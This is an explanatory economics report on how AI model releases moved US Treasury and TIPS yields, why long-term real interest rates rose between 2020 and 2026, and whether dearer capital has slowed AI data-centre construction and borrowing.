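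This test is less decisive for the good-news releases, when yields fell most. Breakeven inflation fell at every maturity around the bad-news releases. Around the good-news releases, it fell only at longer maturities, and only the drop at the longest was even marginally significant. Lower odds of an extreme outcome could still explain most of the fall in yields on shorter bonds. It would be odd for faster progress to make investors expect less from AI, but an impressive model that behaved well might make them less afraid of it.

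Andrews and Farboodi also calculate how much investors' beliefs would have to change to explain the fall. They use forward TIPS yields, the returns implied for years 11 to 20, and assume AI affects growth in those years. A change in expected growth, or in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, shifts all these yields by the same amount. Greater uncertainty about growth lowers the most distant yields most, because a mistake about the growth rate compounds over time.

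They found that the forward yields shifted down by about 0.098 percentage points per release, with no clear tilt. Fewer than 2% of random date lists produced such a large downward shift. In the Ramsey rule, with *d* as the yearly chance of extinction or post-scarcity, the shift is

change in yield = change in g/σ + change in d.

Andrews and Farboodi set σ at 0.5. If the whole shift in yields came from expected growth, investors must have lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points for each release. If it all came from *d*, they must have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance by 0.098 percentage points.

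Multiplied by 30 releases, these figures become a fall of 1.47 points in yearly growth, or of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Neither is believable. The first would remove most of the United States' normal growth. The second requires a yearly chance of at least 2.93% at the start, which is hard to reconcile with a thirty-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022. The totals are too large partly because the calculation uses simple averages, so multiplying by 30 counts the same falls in yields more than once.

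In July 2025, Andrews and Farboodi concluded in *Pricing Transformative AI* that, under a simple model, investors had become less optimistic about growth, less worried about existential risk, or both. A year later, they say only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. They now give more weight to models in which good news about AI increases demand for safe bonds or makes government debt safer, and they say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

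### Open-weight models

All the companies in the main sample keep their best models closed, so customers can use but not download them. Other companies, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Andrews and Farboodi cite a follow-up study by Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones.

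Björkegren's sample has 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The table shows the change in yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, with p-values in brackets.

| Bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury | −19.5 (under 0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 (under 0.01) |
| 30-year Treasury | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (under 0.01) |
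| 10-year TIPS | −12.4 (0.03) | +6.5 (0.25) | 18.9 (0.02) |
| 30-year TIPS | −9.6 (0.05) | +6.8 (0.17) | 16.4 (0.02) |

The rise in real yields around open releases could easily be chance, but the difference between open and closed releases is more reliable. Björkegren found no significant change in yields when he pooled all 47 models, so AI releases as a whole may have had little lasting effect on yields.

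Björkegren suggests that open models might raise yields because many more companies can build on them, which increases demand for investment now. But open models also tend to be less capable than the best closed models, and more of them are Chinese. He divided the releases by score, distance behind the best model and country of origin, and none of these consistently explained the pattern. The direction of the Metaculus forecast, which is the division that matters most in Andrews and Farboodi's results, didn't explain it consistently either.

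That disagreement is a reason to be cautious about both studies. With a few dozen releases and many ways to divide them, some divisions will produce a large contrast by chance. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 Meta and DeepSeek releases to their sample, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less significant.

Open and closed releases are also hard to separate in time. OpenAI released GPT-OSS, an open model, on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5, a closed one, two days later. Björkegren's regression has to estimate opposite effects from almost the same set of days, so its results depend heavily on the releases that came further apart.

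### Early falls, few events and unmoved share prices

Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days, or two to three weeks, before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi think news may have leaked, since companies often let outsiders test a model early. METR, for example, got access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But seven days is much less than two or three weeks, and it isn't obvious how a few testers' impressions would reach enough bond traders to move the Treasury market.

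An early fall could also mean that something else lowers yields around model releases. Andrews and Farboodi checked this by drawing their random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, large technology conferences, Treasury auctions, and days when the government publishes inflation, jobs or retail sales data. Compared with each of these, the fall in long-term yields around good-news releases was still unusually large. It also remained significant at longer maturities when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. These checks make a coincidence with ordinary economic news less likely, though they can't cover every event that affects yields.

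The small number of releases is a more serious weakness. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse sent investors rushing into Treasuries. Leaving out any single date makes little difference, but the result for the good-news releases is no longer statistically significant if certain combinations of two or three dates are left out.

The best evidence against a fluke is that yields also tended to fall around nine more good-news releases from 2025, which were added after the first version of the study. That version concentrated on releases in 2023 and 2024. (An MIT Sloan article about it says it covered 15 releases. The article also mistakenly says that bond prices fell; yields fell, so prices rose.) The 2025 releases are only a partial test on new data, because the estimate for that year alone is imprecise and some of the releases had already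 happened when the first version appeared.

Share prices didn't change to match, and the S&P 500 and Nvidia shares mostly moved as they would have around random dates, whether the news about AI was good or bad. This is evidence against the idea that investors learned something important about AI from these releases, because Nvidia sells chips to several of the companies involved. However, Nvidia's shares are so volatile that a rise of a few per cent over several weeks would be hard to detect with 17 releases. For the market as a whole, the effects of lower interest rates and lower expected growth on share prices could also cancel out.

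Corporate bond yields fell along with Treasury yields around good-news releases. If the releases had mainly made US government debt safer, the gap between the two should have widened, but it didn't. However, companies may have become safer at the same time, which would have kept the gap from widening.

Long-term real yields rose over the whole period, so other forces must have outweighed any downward effect of the releases. Christensen and Rudebusch likewise conclude that AI news doesn't explain the rise in the natural rate since 2020.

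### The AI scare of October 2026

Researchers need averages over many releases because the cause of a single day's movement in yields is hard to identify. On Thursday 15 October 2026, investors sold shares in AI companies after reports that Anthropic's revenue growth had stalled. That morning the ten-year Treasury yield was down 14 basis points and heading for its largest one-day fall in over a year, according to MarketWatch's *Traders pile into bonds and defensive stocks* (2026). The yield ended the day down 9 basis points, at 5.10%.

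In *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, Yardeni (2026) thought investors had lowered their growth forecasts because they doubted the AI investment boom could last. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week. Yields fell even though two reports had just shown higher inflation than economists expected, which would normally raise yields, so the downward pressure must have been strong.

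Traders' existing bets could have contributed to the fall in yields. The ten-year yield fell by about 17 basis points over the whole week, while the Nasdaq 100 share index lost 5.5%. Many funds that follow market trends had bet heavily against Treasuries and had to buy bonds to close those bets, according to 龙 in *10年期收益率单周骤降17基点！AI交易动荡重燃美债避险属性*. Steven Barrow of Standard Bank called the rally a red herring.

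The following Thursday, 22 October, the ten-year yield fell by 19.3 basis points to 4.952%. It was the largest daily move since 10 March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, according to MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026). Robert Tipp of the fund manager PGIM blamed escalation in the Middle East, worsening problems in France and growing doubts about AI. The fall also surprised traders who had expected several more interest-rate rises from the Federal Reserve. No one can say how much of the fall was due to AI, and all of these figures are for nominal yields, so some of it may reflect lower expected inflation.

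That one-day fall was almost twice the roughly 10 basis points that Andrews and Farboodi find over a window of several weeks. If one such day happened by chance to be in one of 17 windows, it would change a simple average by about 1.1 basis points, so a few such days could account for much of the result.

Taken at face value, the October episode also conflicts with the pattern around model releases, because yields fell on bad news about AI rather than good news. Both could be true, because investors learn what AI can do from a new model, while the October reports were about whether AI companies could pay for their data centres. Investors might buy bonds when AI improves because they fear for their jobs, and also when they fear that the investment boom is ending. By 3 December the ten-year yield had risen back to 5.08%, close to its level at the end of 15 October.

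## Why real interest rates rose between 2020 and 2026

Long-term real yields in the United States rose by more than three percentage points between late 2021 and December 2026, even though they tended to fall around AI model releases. Economists and investors mainly attribute the rise to AI investment, government deficits, faster expected productivity growth, or central banks that raised their policy rates and stopped buying bonds. The rise came in stages, which may have had different causes.

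### The record since 2020

| Date | Thirty-year TIPS yield |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | below 0% |
| 2022 average | 0.7% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| Early 2026 | 2.75% |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.96% |
| 20 August 2026 | 3.02% |
| 24 September 2026 | about 2.95% |
| 2 December 2026 | 3.28% |

The 20 August figure comes from Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, and the September one from a follow-up by Kotok.

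More than half of the rise had happened by the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so spending on AI data centres can't have caused much of that part. But the Federal Reserve had raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 4% that year.

Yields climbed again in 2026. According to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), the nominal thirty-year yield rose from a low of 4.632% on 27 February to a high of 5.664% on 5 October. In *Is It Real?* (2026), Chinn found that most of the increase in ten-year yields between 27 February and late September was in real yields, not expected inflation. In August, when the US thirty-year TIPS yield was close to an 18-year high, Robertson reported that ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were also around their highest in more than a decade.

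Central banks then tightened. On 16 September the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate for the first time in three years, to 3.75–4%, in a 12–0 vote (Rogers, 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). It left the rate there on 28 October, although two of the twelve voters wanted another increase. The European Central Bank also raised its rate in September. It then held the rate at 2.5% on 29 October, when inflation was nearly double its target (Euronews, 2026, *ECB holds rates at 2.5%*).

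Real interest rates have risen more at short maturities since August, which helps in judging explanations for the rise. Comparing the yields on five-, ten- and thirty-year TIPS shows roughly how much the implied real yield rose for different future periods.

| Years from now | Rise in implied real yield, 4 August to 2 December |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | about 0.7 points |
| 6–10 | about 0.4 points |
| 11–30 | about 0.2 points |

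A lasting change, such as permanently faster growth, should raise all three by similar amounts. A temporary one, such as tighter monetary policy or an investment boom that investors expect to end, should mostly affect the early years.

### Yields around fiscal, AI and monetary news

Christensen and Rudebusch made the most systematic attempt to explain the rise, studying daily estimates of the natural rate between January 2020 and September 2025. They used four models because each relies on debatable assumptions about how to separate expected short-term rates from premiums. Two use both nominal bonds and TIPS. The other two use only TIPS, so that a mistake about inflation can't distort their results.

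They then listed the dates of fiscal, AI and monetary news. The 52 fiscal dates include official cost estimates for spending bills, the Georgia Senate runoff of January 2021 and votes on the 2025 tax cuts. The 26 AI dates are the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, up to September 2025. The monetary dates are the Federal Reserve's policy meetings.

For each kind of news, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the natural rate over three trading days, from the day before each event to the day after. If fiscal news had caused the rise, the changes around fiscal news should add up to most of it. The table shows the results in basis points, starting from each model's lowest estimate, which came in 2020 or 2021.

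| Model | Total rise | Fiscal windows | AI windows | Fed windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal bonds and TIPS | 96 | 17 | −27 | −31 |
| Nominal bonds, TIPS and surveys, with a liquidity premium | 147 | 34 | −35 | −39 |
| TIPS only | 123 | 18 | −26 | −16 |
| TIPS only, with a liquidity premium | 100 | 21 | −23 | −6 |
| Average | 116 | 23 | −28 | −23 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise. This figure is not statistically significant, and it is probably an upper estimate because Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately included many events. The natural rate fell around AI releases, and the fall was marginally significant in three of the four models. The rate also fell around Federal Reserve meetings.

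Real rates fell by a total of 28 basis points across the three kinds of window. The increase on other days must therefore be larger than the overall rise, at roughly 144 basis points if the windows don't overlap much. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

The economist Sebastian Hillenbrand found that most of the fall in long-term yields between 1989 and 2021 happened in the three-day windows around the Federal Reserve's meetings. He argues that investors look to the Federal Reserve for guidance about the long run, so they may absorb all kinds of economic news when it meets. If they still did so after 2020, the effects of AI and deficits might have appeared around the meetings instead of on the days when the news came out. But the pattern broke down after 2020, when long-term yields rose overall and fell around the meetings.

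The daily averages that Christensen and Rudebusch report also imply that the natural rate explains less than half of the rise in yields. Multiplying these averages by the number of days implies that the forward TIPS yield for the five years starting five years ahead rose by about two percentage points between January 2020 and September 2025. The four estimates of the natural rate over the same future period rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points. They rose by more from their lows because they first fell in 2020 and 2021. In the models, the remaining 1.1 to 1.7 points come from larger premiums. If that is right, explaining the rise in yields requires explaining why investors became less willing to hold long bonds, as well as why they expected higher short-term rates.

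### How a gradual rise could escape the method

The study works best for news that arrives on a known day. Suppose growing AI investment raised the natural rate by one percentage point, spread evenly over the 1,431 trading days in the sample. That is 0.07 basis points a day, so the 75 days in the AI windows would capture only about 5 basis points. The standard error for the total change over those days is about 14 basis points in the first model, so the method would not detect the effect.

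AI investment could plausibly work this way. Investors learn what AI can do from model releases, but they learn how much companies plan to spend from earnings calls, supplier orders and reports of new data centres. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that fiscal and AI news may reach investors gradually, including through earnings calls and rumours. Bond buyers may also demand a slightly higher yield each time another large borrower issues bonds, even if they expected it.

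Researchers could test this idea by checking whether real yields usually rose on the days when large technology companies announced their spending plans. If so, AI investment could be pushing rates up even though model releases don't.

The other proposed causes could also have acted gradually, since government debt accumulates steadily and a central bank can shrink its bond holdings a little each week. The results are therefore evidence against investors suddenly revising their views on the listed dates, but they don't show which gradual cause raised real rates.

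Timing also weakens the case that AI investment raised real rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that most of the increase in the natural rate came between 2021 and 2023, before most of the spending on AI data centres. But their data end in September 2025, so they can't rule out AI as a cause of the second rise in 2026.

### Government deficits

Robin Brooks, an economist who writes about bond markets, thinks deficits are overwhelmingly to blame. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), Brooks starts from an accounting identity. Each part of the economy either saves more than it invests, and lends the difference, or invests more than it saves, and borrows. For the country as a whole,

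household balance + company balance + government balance = current account balance,

where each balance is saving minus investment and companies include banks. When the total is negative, foreigners lend the difference.

During the technology boom that ended in the early 2000s, American nonfinancial companies switched from lending to borrowing, and for a few years they borrowed as much as the country's current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026, these companies were still saving more than they invested, and the government was the large borrower. According to Robertson, the government's deficit was on course to reach $1.9 trillion in 2026, or about 6% of GDP.

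This is good evidence that the government uses far more of the available savings than AI does. It is weaker evidence about why yields rose, because companies can push rates up without becoming net borrowers. Suppose companies save 10% of GDP and invest 8%, so they lend 2% to everyone else. If AI raises their investment to 9.5%, they still lend 0.5%, but that is 1.5% of GDP less for other borrowers. Companies' overall net lending could even stay the same if AI companies borrowed more and the resulting rise in rates led other companies to postpone projects.

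Recent changes also favour AI as an explanation for the rise in 2026. The deficit stayed at around 6% of GDP from 2024 to 2026, while investment by the five largest AI builders was on course to rise by about $375 billion, or 1.2% of GDP, in 2026. Brooks's data also end before the summer, when real yields rose most quickly.

A constant deficit can still raise yields, because it keeps adding to the debt investors must hold. Between 2020 and 2025, the Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year-ahead projection of federal debt by about 20% of GDP. Christensen and Rudebusch calculate that the ten-year nominal yield rose a total of 65 basis points in their fiscal windows. That is about 3 basis points for each additional 1% of GDP in projected debt, broadly in line with earlier studies. The natural rate rose by only 0.3 to 1.5 basis points for each 1%.

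The difference suggests that deficits mainly raise the term premium on long bonds. About 70 of the 200 basis points of the rise in the forward TIPS yield occurred within their fiscal windows, a much larger share than for the natural rate. A study of the Georgia runoff, which they cite, also found that extra government debt affects term premiums more than the natural rate. The estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive, but they support a weaker version of Brooks's view, in which deficits explain perhaps a third of the rise in long-term real yields up to 2025.

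The US Treasury also tried to reduce the supply of long bonds in 2026 by buying some of them back. Brooks, like many investors, saw the larger-than-expected purchases announced in August as an attempt to hold yields down. In September the Treasury offered to buy up to $6 billion of long bonds in one operation, but Kotok reports that investors didn't offer enough for sale. Thirty-year real yields were higher in December than before the programme expanded, though they might have risen further without it.

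### AI investment

The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in 2024 that AI would push real interest rates up, and by 2026 many central bankers agreed. Barr (2026), in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, explained the reasoning most clearly. Companies would want more capital, and households that expected higher wages would save less. Barr describes what should happen if AI succeeds, but does not measure how much of the rise AI had already caused.

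Several central bankers were more definite at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026. According to ifeng, a Chinese news site that summarised a Reuters report, Martins Kazaks of the European Central Bank called AI investment one of the key reasons capital had become more expensive. Lesetja Kganyago, governor of the South African central bank, said the neutral rate was higher but that he couldn't tell by how much. Huw Pill, chief economist of the Bank of England, thought rates might be slightly higher on average. The Bank of Japan gave AI-related demand as one reason for a recent increase in its policy rate.

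None of these officials offered an estimate that separates the effect of AI from the effects of deficits, defence spending and energy prices. AI investment is concentrated in the United States, Japan and other parts of Asia. Al Cattermole of the fund manager Mirabaud told Reuters in August that defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe. AI investment elsewhere could still have contributed to the rise in German yields, because European savers can lend to American companies, and heavy borrowing in one country can raise rates in others.

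Economists at the Minneapolis Fed doubt that AI has put much pressure on rates so far. One of them, McKay, points out that total investment hasn't risen, because weaker spending on things like housing has offset the data-centre boom. But total investment would also stay flat if the boom had pushed up rates and crowded out other investment, as long as savers hardly responded to the higher rates. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether housing weakened because of higher rates or for other reasons.

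Their colleague Cristina Arellano argues that the natural rate depends more on growth in consumption than on growth in output. Technology companies produce about 15% of US output, but technology makes up only 7% of what Americans consume. Under the Ramsey rule, interest rates rise when people expect to consume more in the future, because they then value extra future consumption less. Building a data centre has this effect only once people expect to consume more as a result. On this view, the boom can raise rates now by increasing demand for capital, but it will have a larger and more lasting effect only if households start to benefit.

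Melina and Villa's model gives a rough idea of the possible size. In an IMF working paper, *From Servers to Rates* (2025), Melina and Villa separate computing capital, such as servers, software and networks, from other capital. They estimate the model on US data from 1980 to mid-2024. Computing capital *K* and labour *L* combine into a single input,

E = [a·K^((ε−1)/ε) + b·L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1)),

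where *a* and *b* are weights and ε measures how easily companies can replace one with the other. They estimate that ε is about 1.5. If computing capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 1.5% more of it per worker.

In the model, when it becomes easier to turn investment into useful computing capital, the natural rate first falls slightly because households save more to take advantage of higher returns later. It then rises above its usual level as incomes and spending grow. The early dip can't explain why the natural rate fell around AI releases in Christensen and Rudebusch's study, because they measure the rate expected five to ten years later, when the dip should be over.

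How much the natural rate rises depends on whether computing capital needs workers to be useful or replaces them. If it needs them, wages and consumption increase, and so does the natural rate. If it replaces them, companies invest more in it, but wages grow less and the central bank can keep rates lower. Melina and Villa varied how easily computing capital can replace workers (ε) under two investment forecasts, a cautious one and an ambitious one in which investment exceeds its dot-com peak. Across these cases, the natural rate was at most 0.7 percentage points higher over five years.

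An effect of that size would matter in 2026 but would not explain the whole rise since 2021. In the historical data, changes in the efficiency of computing investment explain only about 3% of movements in the natural rate, even over ten years. That share could be higher now that companies are spending much more. The model also leaves out AI's direct effects on productivity, such as faster research, so it may understate the effect of AI if the technology succeeds.

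### Expected productivity growth

Higher yields might be good news. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested in August that they might reflect expectations of faster productivity growth from AI (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). The Federal Reserve's October statement described productivity growth as strong (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections*).

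But investors would have had to become far more optimistic for this to explain most of the rise in 2026. The ten-year TIPS yield rose by 0.87 percentage points between May and early December. In Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's regressions, real rates rise by an average of 0.53 points with each extra point of expected growth. Investors would therefore have had to raise their ten-year growth forecasts by about 1.6 points a year in a few months. The Ramsey rule with σ = 1 would require a smaller increase of about 0.9 points, but that would still be large for such a short period.

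The pattern across maturities doesn't fit the AI productivity explanation well either. Productivity gains from AI should build up over time, so they should raise the implied yields for the 2030s and 2040s at least as much as those for the next five years. But since August, the yields for the next five years have risen about three times as much as those for years 11 to 30.

The evidence from share prices was mixed. In mid-August many share indices were at record highs, which is consistent with greater optimism. But two weeks later Yasmin reported that chipmakers' shares had fallen by more than 20%, and investors who had just become more confident about AI would be unlikely to sell those shares first. Higher interest rates could explain part of the fall, because they make distant profits less valuable. Manoukian himself didn't think productivity explained everything. In the same interview he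 said bond investors were expecting too many policy rate increases.

Better growth prospects could still explain some of the earlier rise. The natural rate rose while forecasters were becoming less pessimistic after the pandemic, and an increase of a few tenths of a percentage point in expected growth would be hard to distinguish from the other influences.

### Monetary policy and the end of bond buying

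Tighter monetary policy probably explains a good part of the rise since August. Two-year Treasuries yielded 4.86% in early December, according to EconoTimes, about one percentage point more than the Federal Reserve's policy rate. If there was no term premium, investors expected the policy rate to average about one point above its early-December level over the next two years. Real yields rose most around the two-year part of the yield curve.

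Current monetary policy can't easily explain the rise at long maturities, because raising short-term real rates by one percentage point for five years would add only 0.17 points to a thirty-year yield. The thirty-year TIPS yield rose by 0.32 points between August and December, and about half of that came from higher forward rates for years 11 to 30, which current policy should barely affect.

Monetary policy and AI partly overlap as explanations, because heavy spending on data centres adds to inflation. Rugaber (2026), in *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation*, reports that the AI buildout and higher energy prices are both adding to inflation in ways that higher interest rates won't easily curb. If AI companies bid up chip prices and electricians' wages, and the Federal Reserve raises its policy rate in response, AI has raised real yields through the central bank.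 However, energy seems to have mattered more when the Federal Reserve raised rates in September. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* attributes the inflation behind that decision to soaring energy prices.

Central banks also influence long-term yields by buying bonds. When the Federal Reserve bought large amounts of Treasuries in 2020 and 2021, other investors had fewer long bonds to hold and accepted a smaller term premium. The Fed stopped adding to its holdings in March 2022 and soon began to reduce them. Private investors then had to absorb more bonds while the government was borrowing heavily. Max Kitson of Barclays told Reuters that the end of central bank buying was one reason for higher yields.

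The end of large bond purchases by central banks fits the first rise in real rates well. The timing matches, the explanation applies to several countries, and it works through the term premium, which accounts for most of the rise in forward real yields in model estimates. It fits the 2026 rise less well, because the Federal Reserve had stopped its large purchases four years earlier.

The Federal Reserve's meetings didn't themselves push real yields up, but monetary policy may still have done so. In Christensen and Rudebusch's data, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by a total of about 1.2 percentage points in the windows around meetings since 2020. These windows can miss the effects of monetary policy because investors often work out what the Federal Reserve will do before it meets. If a high inflation figure convinces them that rates will rise, yields jump that day, and they may even fall at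 the meeting if the decision is milder than investors expected.

### Slower forces

Christensen and Rudebusch suspect that part of the cause is global, because estimates of the natural rate have risen in many countries. Asian exporters and oil producers might be buying fewer Western assets as trade and finance fragment. Countries are also investing in low-carbon energy, which may have pushed rates up. The inflation after the pandemic reduced the real value of government debt, which could have made investors less willing to treat it as safe. The evidence for this last explanation is poor, since one study that Christensen and Rudebusch cite found that changes in how safe and convenient investors consider government bonds explain little of the rise.

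Ageing should lower real rates, because people nearing retirement hold more savings. At the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in 2025, Adrien Auclert, Hannes Malmberg, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub described the long-run real rate as the result of a race between asset demand and asset supply. Over recent decades demand grew faster, and real rates fell. An older population will keep demanding more assets, but it also costs the government more in pensions and health care. Unless governments raise taxes or cut other spending, the extra debt will add to the supply of assets, which could eventually grow faster than demand and push real rates up.

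This slow race can't explain why yields rose by almost a percentage point between May and December 2026, but it does affect how long high rates might last. If the AI investment boom ended and the Federal Reserve brought inflation back to its target, two of the most likely causes of the 2026 rise would disappear, but the government would still be borrowing about 6% of GDP a year.

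## Whether dearer capital has slowed AI construction so far

Higher real interest rates had not visibly slowed AI construction by autumn 2026. The largest builders invested a record amount in the third quarter, when thirty-year TIPS yielded around 3%. Weaker companies have struggled more, and at least one has promised investors it will borrow less.

### Spending plans as yields rose

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. It also tracks how their plans for all of 2026 changed during the year.

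| Company | Change in plan, January to July | Change in plan, July to October | Latest plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | up by about $35 billion | down by $5 billion | $170 billion |
| Google | up by $20 billion | none | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | up by $20 billion | none | $220 billion |
| Meta | up by $10–15 billion | low end up by $5 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | up by roughly $80 billion or more | high end down by $5 billion | $720–740 billion |

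The plans grew in the first half of the year even though real yields were rising. They have hardly changed since July, but this may not be a sign of restraint, because Microsoft made the only cut and blamed it on late deliveries of capacity by other companies.

Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft also invested about $11 billion less in the third quarter than analysts had expected, based on figures in *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期* (罗, 2026). Alphabet kept its plan for the year and expects to invest much more in 2027, so it seems to have delayed investment rather than cut it.

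These figures respond to interest rates with a delay. A company that ordered chips and signed building contracts in the spring pays for many of them in the autumn, regardless of how bond yields have moved since. Third-quarter spending therefore partly reflects decisions made when thirty-year TIPS yielded about 2.75%. Spending in 2027 will better show the effect of the 3.28% yield reached in December.

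### How much the builders borrow

Estimates of AI borrowing differ mainly because they cover different companies. The narrowest include only the largest technology companies. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports one such estimate, by the Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities, in *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026). The broadest estimate comes from the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, as described in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026).

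| What the estimate covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of the largest AI builders | All of 2025 | $108 billion |
| Bonds of the largest AI builders | 2026, to mid-August | almost $220 billion |
| Bonds of five cloud companies | 2026, to 8 October | $229 billion |
| Bonds of cloud companies and data-centre developers | 2026, to late October | almost $368 billion |
| Debt tied to advanced computing | 2026, to October | over $680 billion |

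The two figures for 2025 and mid-August come from Robertson, but the next row comes from a different compiler, so the apparent pause in bond sales after mid-August may not be real. By these figures, the largest companies sold nearly $7 billion of bonds a week until mid-August, but only about $9 billion in total over the following eight weeks, as yields approached their October peak. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the same five companies.

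All the estimates show a large increase in borrowing. According to Tianfeng, the five cloud companies sold no more than $50 billion of bonds in any year from 2018 to 2024. Debt tied to advanced computing rose from less than 6% of nonfinancial companies' investment-grade bond sales in 2023 to about 31% in 2026.

On average, though, the largest companies could still have paid for their data centres without borrowing. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) summarises a study of ten large US technology companies. From late 2024 to mid-2026, the data-centre builders among them invested an average of $196.4 billion a quarter, and their operations brought in $197.5 billion. They borrowed a net $30.2 billion a quarter, about 15% of their investment. Their payments to shareholders and additions to cash holdings together came to about $31 billion a quarter,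 almost the same as their net borrowing.

A company in that position can respond to expensive debt by paying its shareholders less. The builders' payouts have already fallen from 27.1% of operating cash flow in an earlier period to 13.6%.

They are now less able to do this. Alphabet invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was −$9.1 billion (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It was the second negative quarter in a row. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, 27% less than a year earlier.

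Even so, higher rates cost the five cloud companies very little compared with their profits. An extra half a percentage point on all the bonds they had sold by 8 October would cost them about $1.1 billion a year. Microsoft alone made an operating profit of $45.9 billion in the third quarter.

Long bonds also delay the effect of higher interest rates. Most of the bonds that the largest builders sold in 2025 had maturities of more than five years, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). A company that borrowed for ten years at a fixed rate in 2025 will keep that rate until 2035, even if market rates rise.

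Patterson and Mallaby report in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would like AI companies to sell more medium-term bonds and fewer long-term ones. This could ease pressure on long-term Treasury yields, but the companies would have to refinance sooner, so a further rise in interest rates would hurt them more.

### Why weaker companies pay more

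A credit spread is the difference between the yield on a company's bond and the yield on a Treasury bond of similar maturity. In November the Federal Reserve reported that spreads on investment-grade bonds had changed little since its previous report, while spreads on high-yield bonds, issued by riskier companies, had widened slightly. Both were still below their long-run medians, according to Yicai. Investment-grade companies were therefore paying more to borrow mainly because Treasury yields had risen.

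Those are averages for all kinds of companies, and some AI borrowers, such as CoreWeave, are in a much worse position. CoreWeave's bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar in October. A five-year bond that pays 9% a year and trades at 80 cents, for example, earns its buyer about 15% a year. A company whose bonds trade like that would probably have to offer a similar return to borrow more. The extra six percentage points would matter far more to it than the half-point rise in the thirty-year real yield during 2026.

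Bond buyers were already becoming more selective in August, withdrawing a much larger share of their initial orders before deals closed, according to 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (2026). Even so, by 17 August companies had sold $145.2 billion of highly rated US bonds that month, more than in any previous August.

Oracle shows how lenders and shareholders can restrain a builder. Its long-term debt grew from $96 billion to $149 billion in a year, and it had only $31.3 billion in cash, according to 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). In July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Many funds can't buy bonds rated below that.

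On 28 October Oracle said it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing before its 2030 financial year and expected to invest less in financial 2029. Its shares rose by as much as 13% that day, 罗 reports. This is the clearest case of financing limiting a large company's plans. But Oracle's investors were worried about its cash flow and dependence on customers such as OpenAI, so the safe real rate was probably a minor part of the problem.

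### Borrowing on someone else's credit

A developer can avoid paying a high interest rate by signing a long lease with a financially stronger company, such as Microsoft, and borrowing against the promised rent. Lenders care less about the developer's own finances because they expect Microsoft to pay the rent.

The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven large technology companies, none of which appear on their balance sheets as debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings:

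| Commitment | Amount, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $0.115 trillion |

The total is the most the companies could owe, and it counts payments due decades from now in full. At an interest rate of 7%, $1 paid in twenty years is worth only about 26 cents today. Guarantees make up about 4% of the total, and the companies pay on them only if another company fails to pay or an asset loses too much value.

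But individual guarantees can be huge. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a data-centre campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio. OpenAI is to pay rent there, and Nvidia will have to pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying.

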